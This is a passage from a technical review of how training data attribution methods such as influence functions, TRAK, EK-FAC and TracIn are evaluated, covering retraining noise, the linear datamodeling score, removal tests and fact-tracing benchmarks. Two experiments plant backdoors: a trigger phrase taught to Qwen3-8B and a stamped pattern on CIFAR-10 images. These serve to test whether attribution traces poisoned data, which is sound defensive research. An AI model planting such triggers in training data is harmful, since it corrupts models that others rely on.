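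In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated this kind of test on larger networks. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with a stochastic solver made only a slight difference, so the solver was not the main cause of the low correlations.

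The table shows their rank correlations for image classifiers trained with weight decay. The query is the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each correlation comes from one query and its 40 highest-scoring training images. With so few images, chance can move a correlation by about 0.3, so the downward trend is more believable than the gap between any two neighbouring rows. Weight decay did not always help. ResNet-18 did better without it on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of 0.69.

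On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the original model for two more passes without removing any images, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. Continued training can therefore change the loss far more than removing one of 1.2 million images. Bae and colleagues later separated this effect from the others and found that influence functions track the proximal Bregman response function much better than they track retraining.

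These experiments predate both EK-FAC influence functions and the LDS, and a low correlation in them could come from the estimate or from the retraining. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the cause unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), and re-examined the metrics and procedures behind the tests.

### How training noise hides a single removal

Suppose removing one of 50,000 images raises the loss on a query by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. To measure the rise with a standard error of 0.0005, an experimenter would have to train about 20,000 models with the image and 20,000 without it.

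Random halves largely avoid this problem. If every image had an effect of 0.001, half of them positive and half negative, and the effects were additive, the standard deviation of the expected loss across random halves would be about 0.11. That is twice the training noise, so a few models per subset are enough.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the noise directly in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10, few enough to test every pair of training and test images. For each removal, they compared 50 models trained with the image to 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 consisted of the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. For each pair, they computed a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. The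 table gives the mean p-values for a two-layer convolutional network.

| Dataset | Only the data order varies | The initialisation varies |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three classes | 0.025 | 0.331 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.487 | 0.692 |

Changing the initialisation obscured the effect of removing an example more than changing the data order did. Larger models were also noisier. When only the data order varied, the mean p-value on MNIST rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer with a fine-tuning adapter.

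These values probably exaggerate the problem. In a well-calibrated test, p-values average 0.5 when there is no effect, so averages of 0.69 and 0.79 suggest that the test is too conservative. One likely reason is that it compares every run with every other run. If the runs with and without an image share starting points, comparing only runs with the same starting point would remove much of the noise.

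In most of the experiments, some pairs had clear effects, but these pairs were rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on them, although finding them requires repeated retraining.

They also averaged the attribution scores over the runs. In their MNIST experiment, the average scores of influence functions, the gradient dot product and gradient cosine did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effects, but all three correlated considerably with the effect of one additional training step on the example. Ten runs may be too few to reveal a weak relationship with retraining. The 2,550-run GPT-2 test, which used 50 seeds and shared initialisations, found correlations of up to about 0.4 on its small training set.

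A score can stay the same across seeds without being more accurate. On MNIST with varying initialisations, gradient cosine had a mean p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the effects it was supposed to predict. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence.

### Predicting a distribution of models

If training can produce many different models from the same data, removing an example changes the distribution of possible models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat this change as the target of attribution. They argue that a low leave-one-out correlation may only mean that the experiment used too few runs to distinguish two very similar distributions.

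They measure the change in several ways. Suppose three runs with an example give outputs of 1, 2 and 3, and three runs without it give 0, 2 and 4. The mean stays at 2, so the example's mean influence is zero. The variance rises from 0.67 to 2.67, so removing the example makes the result of any single run less predictable. The Wasserstein distance is the root mean square of the gaps between the two sets of outputs when paired in sorted order, which is 0.82 here.

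The same thing happened in a small regression task. The example whose removal changed the distribution most, by Wasserstein distance, had only a modest effect on the mean, but models trained without it disagreed much more. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal would change the variance but barely affect the mean, and retraining confirmed the predictions. The usual LDS cannot detect such effects because it compares predictions with average outputs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that use the variance or the Wasserstein distance instead.

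To predict the new distribution without retraining, they take several trained models, shift each model's parameters by its predicted response to the removal, and collect the resulting outputs. The predicted response can come from unrolling or from an influence function. They prove that the two predictions eventually agree, apart from a component in flat directions, if training settles into a local minimum and several technical conditions hold. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. Influence functions can therefore be useful without a unique minimum, although the proof does not cover models whose training stopped early.

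Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. This is weak evidence that the methods can rank examples. Removing one example from a large dataset hardly changes the distribution, so a method that always predicted no change would also approximate it well.

### When the effect itself shrinks

Retraining more times reduces noise, but it cannot help if the effect is close to zero. Zheng Dai and David Gifford studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and published the results in Nature Communications in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they built image generators from many smaller components, each trained on a different subset of the data. Switching off every component trained on a particular image gives an exact version of the generator without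 that image, without retraining.

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford produced the versions that result from removing different pieces of training data, then measured the distance between the original and the version that differed most from it. Across 24 image generators, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, this distance shrank as a power of the training set size. If the exponent were one half, for example, the distance at 160,000 images would be one twenty-fifth of the distance at 256.

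The effect also shrank when they removed a fixed fraction of the data, so each image's smaller share of the data does not fully explain the decline. They found the same pattern when they trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, so the generators' unusual design probably did not cause it. It is still unknown whether language models behave this way.

Leave-one-out effects are of limited use as a ground truth when they are all nearly zero, even if an experimenter can compute them exactly. A method that scores every image as zero would be almost exactly right about the size of the effects but would provide no ranking. Data can also be important despite near-zero effects, because near-duplicates of a removed image can make up for its absence.

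Removing random halves of the training data may not always be enough either. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on enough data assigns almost the same probability to a generated image whichever half they remove. In an LDS experiment that measured this probability, attribution methods would have very little variation to predict.

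### Three parts of an influence question

Even without noise, two methods can disagree because they predict different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an influence question by the measured output, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that follows. The intervention might be removing the example or giving it extra weight, and the training process might be a single gradient step or retraining from scratch. Changing any of these can change the correct ranking of training examples.

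They tested this with a logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST images. Its regularised loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the effects accurately and without training noise. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples under different versions of the question. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table also shows how many of the top 50 examples the two rankings have in common.

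| Part varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Shared top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | Loss and log-odds | 1.000 | 50 |
| Measured output | Loss and margin over the best wrong class | 0.747 | 47 |
| Measured output | Loss and correct-class logit | 0.408 | 40 |
| Intervention | Removal and very small extra weight | 0.980 | 47 |
| Intervention | Removal and large extra weight | 0.771 | 30 |
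| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 46 |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 19 |

The last row compares the effect of a single gradient step with the response of a model that settles at a new minimum. A τ of 0.043 means the two rankings put only 52% of pairs in the same order, so they are almost unrelated overall. However, they share 19 of their top 50 examples, when chance would give between two and three. A user who reads only the top results would see more agreement than the correlation suggests.

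For a single model, the loss and the log-odds rank examples identically because the loss always falls when the log-odds rise. The rankings can differ when the experimenter averages over seeds. Suppose two runs without example A have log-odds of 0 and 6, and two runs without example B both have log-odds of 2. Removing B does more harm as measured by average log-odds (2 compared with 3), but removing A does more harm as measured by average loss (0.35 compared with 0.13).

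Li and colleagues then kept the question fixed to isolate approximation error. When they gave an example a tiny extra weight, the inverse-Hessian score closely matched the re-optimised model, but the match got worse as the weight grew. Likewise, the gradient dot product was less accurate at predicting the change in loss from a single step when that step was larger. It still accurately predicted the change in the logit, which is linear in this model's parameters.

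A check with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave a similar τ of 0.058 between the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings. In the same check, the rankings from removing an example and from giving it extra weight were uncorrelated, and the signs of the effects agreed for 5% to 11% of examples, far below the 50% expected from unrelated effects. This second result is harder to interpret, because something that shifted all the effects together, such as unfinished training, could explain it better than a real difference between the two interventions.

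### Which question each method answers

Li and colleagues classify TracIn and influence functions in this way. TRAK's derivation and the design of the LDS provide the other rows.

| Method or test | Measured output | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Query's loss | Extra weight on one example | Small steps at the checkpoints, ignoring later steps |
| TRAK | Log-odds of the correct class | Removal of one example | One Newton step in a linearised model, averaged over networks |
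| EK-FAC influence function | Usually the query's loss or log-probability | Tiny change in one example's weight | Re-optimisation close to the trained parameters |
| Leave-one-out test | Chosen by the experimenter | Removal of one example | Usually retraining from scratch |
| LDS | Chosen by the experimenter | Removal of a random subset, often half the data | Retraining from scratch, usually averaged over seeds |

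None of the three methods estimates exactly what either test measures. To find out whether a method scores low because its estimates are inaccurate, an experimenter can first compare them with accurate values of the quantity it is meant to estimate. TracIn did well in such a comparison on a small MNIST network, so its low LDS probably comes mostly from leaving out the effect of later training steps.

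Part of EK-FAC's shortfall is estimation error, because ASTRA usually reaches a higher LDS using the same formula with a more accurate inverse. TRAK's projection also adds error, and its averaging over networks changes the target from one model to the average model. When two methods estimate the same quantity and still disagree, at least one must be inaccurate, but the disagreement does not show which.

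If a method scores low because it estimates something other than the effect of deletion, that explains the score but doesn't make the method any more useful for predicting deletion. A developer who wants to know what would happen if a file were deleted gains little from an accurate estimate of the effect of one gradient step.

The choice of measured output also affects practical tasks. Li and colleagues gave 20% of CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and used attribution to find the images that most harmed predictions on a clean set. When the measured output was the loss, 54% of the images in the top tenth of TracIn's ranking had wrong labels. Switching to the correct-class logit raised that share to 83%. The same switch lowered the share from 65% to 49% for an influence function computed with LiSSA, which did best, at 78%, with the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring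 wrong class.

In another test, they trained the language model Qwen3-8B on data in which a tenth of the examples taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Measuring influence on the logit of the answer instead of the loss on the whole response raised the share of these examples in TracIn's top tenth from 50% to 84%. For TRAK it rose only from 11% to 20%, so a better choice of output does not make every method accurate.

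### When the wrong output scores better

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found a case in which the attribution formula worked better with a different output from the one the experiment measured. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to an image, and its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. The experiment measured this loss, so its gradient would seem the safest choice for TRAK. The researchers replaced it with gradients of other functions, some of which ignore the actual noise, and named the result D-TRAK. The table gives the LDS on CIFAR-2.

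| Function whose gradient TRAK uses | Held-out images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.224 | 0.155 |
| Squared length of the predicted noise | 0.324 | 0.239 |
| Average of the predicted noise | 0.304 | 0.215 |
| Bound on the image's log-probability | 0.132 | 0.058 |

Using the squared length of the prediction has no theoretical justification here, yet it raised the LDS by about half for generated images. The substitution in the last row did not help. Zheng and colleagues could not explain why D-TRAK worked better.

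Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who studied diffusion models, pointed out that the substitution also changes TRAK's curvature matrix, because TRAK builds the matrix from the same gradients. Replacing the noise would not change the Gauss-Newton matrix used by EK-FAC, which does not depend on the actual noise. They compared the methods on generated images and tuned each method's damping. The table gives the LDS on CIFAR-2 for two measured outputs, the training loss and the bound on the image's log-probability.

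| Method | Loss | Log-probability bound |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.103 | 0.053 |
| D-TRAK | 0.209 | 0.185 |
| EK-FAC, correct output | 0.267 | 0.136 |
| EK-FAC, loss in place of the bound | – | 0.271 |
| One retrained model per subset | 0.503 | 0.437 |

For the loss, EK-FAC with the correct output beat D-TRAK and was much less sensitive to damping. At the default settings, EK-FAC still reached 0.262, while D-TRAK fell to 0.001. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that Zheng and colleagues had chosen D-TRAK's changes directly for their effect on the LDS.

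The puzzle remained with a better curvature matrix. With the log-probability bound as the measured output, EK-FAC's LDS doubled when the query gradient came from the loss instead of the bound, even though the curvature matrix and training gradients stayed the same. The loss and the bound combine the same prediction errors across noise levels, but with different weights. Errors at higher noise levels generally worked well as substitutes for those at lower levels, and sometimes predicted the effects of retraining better than the correct errors did. This may be because a noisy estimate of the right quantity can rank subsets worse than a more reliable estimate of a closely related one.

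## Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining

Deleting hundreds of examples that all support the same query can change the output far more than deleting one, so top-ranked removal is less affected by training noise than leave-one-out tests. Unlike the linear datamodeling score (LDS), it doesn't measure how well a method ranks the examples below the cut-off. A method that found the 200 most important images in CIFAR-10 and scored the other 49,800 at random would do well on this test, but its LDS could be close to zero.

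This test also requires more retraining than evaluation with random halves of the training data. The experimenter must train new models for each method, query and number of deletions, instead of reusing one collection of models to evaluate every method on every query.

### Deleting the query's own class

A method can pass this test using only the query's class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the query is a cat, deleting 1,200 random images removes about 120 cats. Deleting 1,200 cats removes almost a quarter of them, which makes a retrained network less likely to classify any image as a cat. A method that returned cats at random would therefore beat the random control. The LDS is less exposed to this problem because the number of cats in a random half of the data varies little, averaging 2,500 with a standard deviation of about 34.

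Methods differ in how strongly they favour the query's class. In Hanawa and colleagues' tests, gradient cosine nearly always ranked an example of the predicted class first, while the influence function usually did not.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* removes this advantage by restricting every method to training examples of the query's class. Otherwise the experiment follows the design Bae and colleagues used to test SOURCE. It covers ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a small MLP on a quarter of FashionMNIST, and BERT on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The queries are 100 correctly classified test images from each image dataset and 50 test examples from RTE. For each query, the experimenters deleted the top-ranked examples in six increasing amounts, up to 1,200 on CIFAR-10, 300 on FashionMNIST and 120 on RTE. They retrained from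 the same initialisation with the same data order and checked whether the new model got the query wrong.

Removing the examples ranked highest by TRAK and retraining caused more errors on CIFAR-10 than doing the same with any other established method. EK-FAC's rankings caused the most errors on FashionMNIST and RTE, and the gradient dot product's did not cause the most on any of the three datasets. All the methods used a single trained model, so TRAK lacked the ensemble that accounts for much of its LDS.

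The paper also introduces methods that estimate how much more uncertain the model would be about the query without a group of examples. They pick examples one at a time, accounting for those already picked, so near-duplicates do not fill the list. On FashionMNIST they beat every established method at each number of deletions. On CIFAR-10 they did about as well as TRAK, and on RTE they did worse than EK-FAC when the number of deletions was small. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because the experimenters tuned the new methods' main setting on removal experiments with other queries, whereas EK-FAC used a fixed rule for its damping.

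Restricting the candidates also excludes some training examples that may support the query. For instance, a picture of a dog may help a network recognise fur and so support a query that shows a cat.

### Exam questions and a model with 7 billion parameters

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested whether influence scores, which predict changes in a continuous quantity such as the loss, also identify data that affects a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere on 10,000 examples from RACE, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on 50 validation questions, removed the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest with five seeds. Their version of TracIn used only the final checkpoint,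 which makes it the gradient dot product. The table shows the average accuracy on the 50 questions.

| Examples deleted | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| 1,500 | 83% | 78% | 76% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest hurt performance the most in every row. But each question is worth two percentage points, so EK-FAC's lead over TracIn was one to three questions. The standard deviation across seeds was as high as five points. EK-FAC's deletions did significantly more harm than random ones, at the 5% level, in two of the four rows, and TracIn's did in one.

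In two companion experiments, deleting the examples chosen by EK-FAC also harmed performance more than deleting those chosen by TracIn. On DROP, where the model writes short answers to questions about a passage, accuracy after deleting 2,000 of 8,000 training examples was 57% with random deletions, 43% with TracIn and 38% with EK-FAC, though the two methods were level at 1,000 deletions. The gap was clearer for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, where deleting 300 passages chosen by EK-FAC raised perplexity by 0.90 more than random deletions did, compared with 0.30 for TracIn.

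Ruis and colleagues suggest that the gap was wider for GPT-2 because it was trained for longer. GPT-2 was trained for three passes over its data, while the 7-billion-parameter model was trained for only one on DROP, and curvature matters more as the number of steps grows. This fits the formula behind SOURCE, which behaves like TracIn in any direction where training has not yet settled. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong. Ruis and colleagues therefore treat a significant fall in accuracy as evidence for a method, without counting the lack of one against it.

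### Tracing facts back to documents

For factual statements, people can label the training documents that should influence a model's answer. The 2022 benchmark FTRACE-TREX has about 1.56 million short training examples made from encyclopedia abstracts, each with a word or phrase blanked out. Its queries are fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, and its labels mark the training examples that state each fact. Researchers can use the labels to test retrieval, by checking whether a method ranks the labelled examples highly. They can also test whether the model stops answering a query correctly after they remove the method's highest-ranked examples and retrain.

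The usual baseline for retrieval is BM25, a keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model or its gradients. It scores a document by the words that the document and the query share. Rare words count more than common ones, long documents score lower than short ones with the same matches, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With typical settings and a document of average length, two occurrences of a word count 1.4 times as much as one, and ten count 2.2 times as much.

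Park and colleagues ran both tests in 2023 with mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. They measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which scores a query 1 if its highest-ranked labelled example is first in the ranking, one half if it is second, one third if it is third, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

The removal test reversed the ranking of BM25 and TRAK. Park and colleagues took 50 facts that the fine-tuned model answered correctly, deleted training examples and retrained. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on these facts fell by 34% after deleting the examples ranked highest by TRAK, 10% after deleting those ranked highest by BM25, and 12% after deleting every labelled example.

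A model retrained without any of the documents that state a fact can still answer a question about it. Park and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The model may combine other facts. If it learns that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, it can say which country has the largest pyramid, although neither sentence would be labeled for that question. It may also have learned a pattern of language. A sentence saying that people from Bulgaria are Bulgarian can help it work out that people from Korea are Korean. Some labels may also be wrong.

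The model may also have partly learned a fact during pretraining. The benchmark counts a fact as new if the pretrained model's top answer is wrong, but the right answer may have been a close second. Training on similar questions could then be enough to make it the top answer.

### The same test with equal deletions

The two smaller falls in the 2023 experiment may not reflect the deletions at all. Park and colleagues measured each fall from 100%, because they had chosen only facts that the original model answered correctly. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained mT5-small on all the data with new random seeds, and it answered only 86% of such facts correctly on average. A change of seed could therefore by itself account for a fall of 10% or 12%. The number of deleted examples also varied by method, because Park and colleagues deleted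 the top 500 examples for each fact and these lists overlap more for some methods than for others. In reruns by Yu and colleagues, the total ranged from 4,800 to 18,200.

The 2026 experiment corrects both problems. It compares each retrained model with a control trained on all the data with the same seed, and it deletes the same number of examples for every method. The largest number of deletions is 11,522, the total number of labelled examples for the 50 facts in the test. The experimenters selected examples by taking the next-ranked one for each fact in turn until they reached that total. TRAK used one model instead of the ten in the 2023 experiment. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after 11,522 deletions.

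| Examples deleted | Published method | Negative log-odds | Negative log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| BM25 | 15 | – | – |
| All labelled examples | 9 | – | – |

Of the methods in their published forms, only EK-FAC caused a larger drop than BM25. The gradient dot product and EK-FAC differ here only in the curvature correction, which increased the drop from 7 points to 30. This difference is much larger than on RACE.

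The other two columns show the effect of changing how the methods score training documents. Yu and colleagues replaced the gradient of the training loss with the gradient of the negative log-odds, which helped all three methods. TRAK gained the most. Its 40 points (standard error 4) are close to EK-FAC's 44 (standard error 2), so these results do not settle which is better. With only 2,000 deletions, the best version of EK-FAC had a clearer lead, with a fall of 20 points compared with 13 for TRAK and 11 for the dot product.

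Some of this damage is the text equivalent of deleting the query's class. Many facts in the benchmark share a relation, such as a person's place of birth. Deleting the examples that EK-FAC chose with both changes also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations by 14 points, and deleting those that TRAK chose with negative log-odds lowered it by 12. The deleted examples evidently included some that taught the model how to answer a whole type of question. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points. Accuracy on the 50 target facts still fell about three times as much as on related facts, so the methods did find data specific to the queries.

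### Why cross-entropy hides what a model has learned

A language model's usual training loss for one token is the cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The negative log-odds is

**N = −log( p / (1 − p) ) = −log p + log(1 − p)**

This is the log-odds from TRAK's derivation with the sign reversed. The derivatives with respect to p are −1/p for L and −1/(p(1 − p)) for N, so the two gradients for a token differ by the same factor as before:

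**∇L = (1 − p) · ∇N**

When p is 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore a hundredth as long as the other one. This factor does not affect the ranking for a query with a one-token answer. But a training document contains many tokens, each with its own value of p, and the tokens the model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the total.

Suppose a document contains the answer to a query and 100 unrelated tokens. With negative log-odds as the measurement, the answer token contributes 1 to the score, and each unrelated token contributes 0.05 or −0.05 at random. The model gives the answer token a probability of 0.99 and each unrelated token 0.5.

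| Scoring rule | Answer token | Typical total from unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | ±0.25 |
| Negative log-odds | 1 | ±0.5 |

Under cross-entropy, this document is nearly impossible to tell apart from one without the answer. Under negative log-odds, it usually ranks higher, but the unrelated tokens still add noise. Yu and colleagues call this problem dilution and reduce it by averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. In the example, the document with the answer would average 0.145, and a document without it would average 0.05.

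The top-ten rule made little difference on FTRACE-TREX. For methods that already used negative log-odds, it changed the drops by −6 to +4 points. The target in each FTRACE-TREX training example is only a short answer, which probably leaves less unrelated text to dilute the score.

TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, so the change only removes its weight, 1 − c. On CIFAR-2, removing the same weight lowered the LDS. The ensemble probably explains the opposite results. About half of the networks in Park and colleagues' ensemble had never trained on a given image, so the average weight reflected how poorly networks that had not trained on it predicted its label. The single model in the 2026 experiment had trained on every document, which pushes the weight towards zero for the documents it had learned best.

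Deleting a document can have an effect even when its weight, 1 − c, is near zero. The full Newton step for logistic regression divides this weight by 1 − h, where the leverage h is close to 1 for an example that the model has fitted individually. If 1 − c is 0.01 and 1 − h is 0.02, the result is 0.5, fifty times the weight alone. TRAK, EK-FAC and the gradient dot product all omit this division, so they can underestimate the effect of deleting memorised documents.

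This argument helps explain the improvement, but it does not show that negative log-odds is the correct replacement. Yu and colleagues chose it after trying versions of TRAK without the weight and finding that they worked better. For a model that minimises cross-entropy, the influence function still requires the cross-entropy gradient.

### Facts repeated across many documents

To study dilution under controlled conditions, the same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. In each fact, a made-up function returns the same made-up value for every input. Since the names of the functions and values are new tokens, the model cannot have learned the facts anywhere else. The researchers wrote between 1 and 50 documents for each of 50 functions and tested whether the methods could find them. Recall is the share of a fact's N documents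 that appear in the top N of the ranking. Random ranking would give a recall of 0.02.

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TracIn, eight checkpoints | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
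| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, but much of that drop was caused by compressing the gradients. A version that compressed them less still found half of the documents when there were 50 per fact, and it did slightly better than EK-FAC. The task was easy for BM25 because the function's name appears in both the query and the correct documents.

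Falling recall does not necessarily mean that a method is wrong. Deleting one of 50 documents that contain the same fact should have little effect, as with near-duplicates. A method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly would therefore score all 50 near zero and could fail this test. Every model also trained for about 1,000 steps, so the number of times each document was used in training fell from 200 with one document per fact to four with 50.

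The gradients did contain the missing information. With negative log-odds and the top-ten rule, EK-FAC and the gradient dot product both found at least 99% of the documents, however many documents there were per fact. With negative log-odds, the tokens that gave the answer appeared among the ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance, compared with roughly the chance rate or less under cross-entropy.

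The changes helped less on a harder task, in which the model learned invented rules for sorting objects, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to one queue and all other suitcases to another. EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 again found everything.

For 5,000 documents and 200 queries, TRAK took less than 3 hours on one A100, compared with 28 hours for TracIn and 39 for EK-FAC. The EK-FAC figure also includes the time to compute the gradient dot product, gradient cosine and token-level scores.

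### When retrieval and removal disagree

On FTRACE-TREX, a method's retrieval score is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls when its highest-ranked examples are removed and the model is retrained. In 2026, removing BM25's highest-ranked examples deleted 76% of the labelled examples and lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing those ranked highest by the best version of EK-FAC deleted 28% and lowered accuracy by 46 points.

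The two tests agreed better in *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models. *DATE-LM* replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google, to stop keyword search from finding the answers through shared words. The model then learned a false fact. The table shows the share of supporting documents that each method ranked in its top 50.

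| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – |

BM25 lost its lead, although it still beat the gradient dot product on the largest model. Jiao and colleagues also retrained models and report that deleting the data found by attribution methods changed the factual answers most. The use of false facts may explain why the retrieval and removal results agreed here. A model can learn a true fact from many sources, including its pretraining data, but it is unlikely to repeat an invented one unless it was trained on the altered documents. The labels for invented facts therefore come much closer to identifying the documents that caused the answer.

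Even so, retrieval can rank the gradient methods differently from removal. In *DATE-LM*, EK-FAC was hardly better at retrieval than the gradient dot product, and gradient cosine beat both. On FTRACE-TREX, removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest did four times as much damage as removing those the dot product ranked highest. The models and data differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but someone who saw only the retrieval scores might conclude that the curvature correction was not worth computing.

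The contrast is sharper in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, which includes a retrieval test on CIFAR-10. The experimenters stamped a small black-and-white pattern on 50 training images per class and gave those images the label of the next class, so the network learned to mislabel any image with the pattern. For a stamped test image, TRAK's top 50 included only 1% of the 50 responsible images, no better than random selection. EK-FAC's top 50 included 6%, and representation similarity's included 98.5%. Yet TRAK had been the best of the established methods in the removal test on the same dataset, which used ordinary queries. Confidence may again be part of the explanation, because the network had learned the stamped images almost perfectly, and in both TRAK and EK-FAC the score of a training image shrinks as the model becomes more confident about it.

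Labels can also mark relevant examples as irrelevant. In another version of the function experiment, Yu and colleagues added one short decoy for every real document. Each decoy copied the wording of the query and ended in the correct value, but named a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to zero and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. This was partly an artefact of scoring. The decoys were about 12 tokens long, compared with about 240 for the real documents, so averaging over tokens diluted them less. The model had also learned the decoys less well, so TRAK gave them about 20 times the weight.

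But the decoys were the only training documents with the same wording as the query, and they taught the model to follow that wording with the right value. Deleting them might well make the model less likely to answer correctly. If so, a method that ranked them highly would pass the removal test even though it failed the retrieval test. Retraining without the decoys would show how much of the low recall is due to errors in the method's ranking.

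## How much of a benchmark score is measurement error

The outputs of retrained models depend partly on chance, so removal tests can give misleading results even when a method's attribution scores are right. In November 2026, Vary and colleagues measured how much three sources of error distort the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and retrained outputs. The sources were noise in the retrained models, noise in the attribution scores, and the use of too few training subsets. All three usually make a method look worse than it is.

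The researchers trained far more models than a benchmark normally needs. They then drew small samples of these models to see how much a test with fewer models would have differed from the full result.

| Task | Random halves | Seeds per half | Models | Queries | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 | TRAK, EK-FAC, SOURCE |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 | TRAK, EK-FAC, TracIn |
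| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 | TRAK, EK-FAC, TracIn |

The first two tasks copy the training set-up of Park and colleagues (2023), and the third copies that of Bae and colleagues, so the noise estimates should apply fairly directly to those earlier benchmarks. On WikiText-2, an EK-FAC ensemble of ten models reached an LDS of 0.464 with five seeds per subset, close to the 0.468 that earlier work reported for this set-up.

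### Noise in the retrained models

Let F(S) be the output on a query averaged over every possible seed, for models trained on subset S. An experimenter who trains R models on S and averages their outputs gets F(S) plus some leftover noise. This noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so on average it does not change the covariance between predictions and outputs. But it does increase the variance of the outputs, from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. Here σ_F² is the variance of F across subsets, and σ_ε² is the variance between seeds on the same subset. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the extra variance shrinks it:

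**measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)**

In this formula, λ is the noise-to-signal ratio σ_ε²/σ_F², not the damping. Charles Spearman described this shrinkage of the correlation, known as attenuation, in 1904. The formula is exact for the Pearson correlation, and the Spearman correlation shrinks in much the same way.

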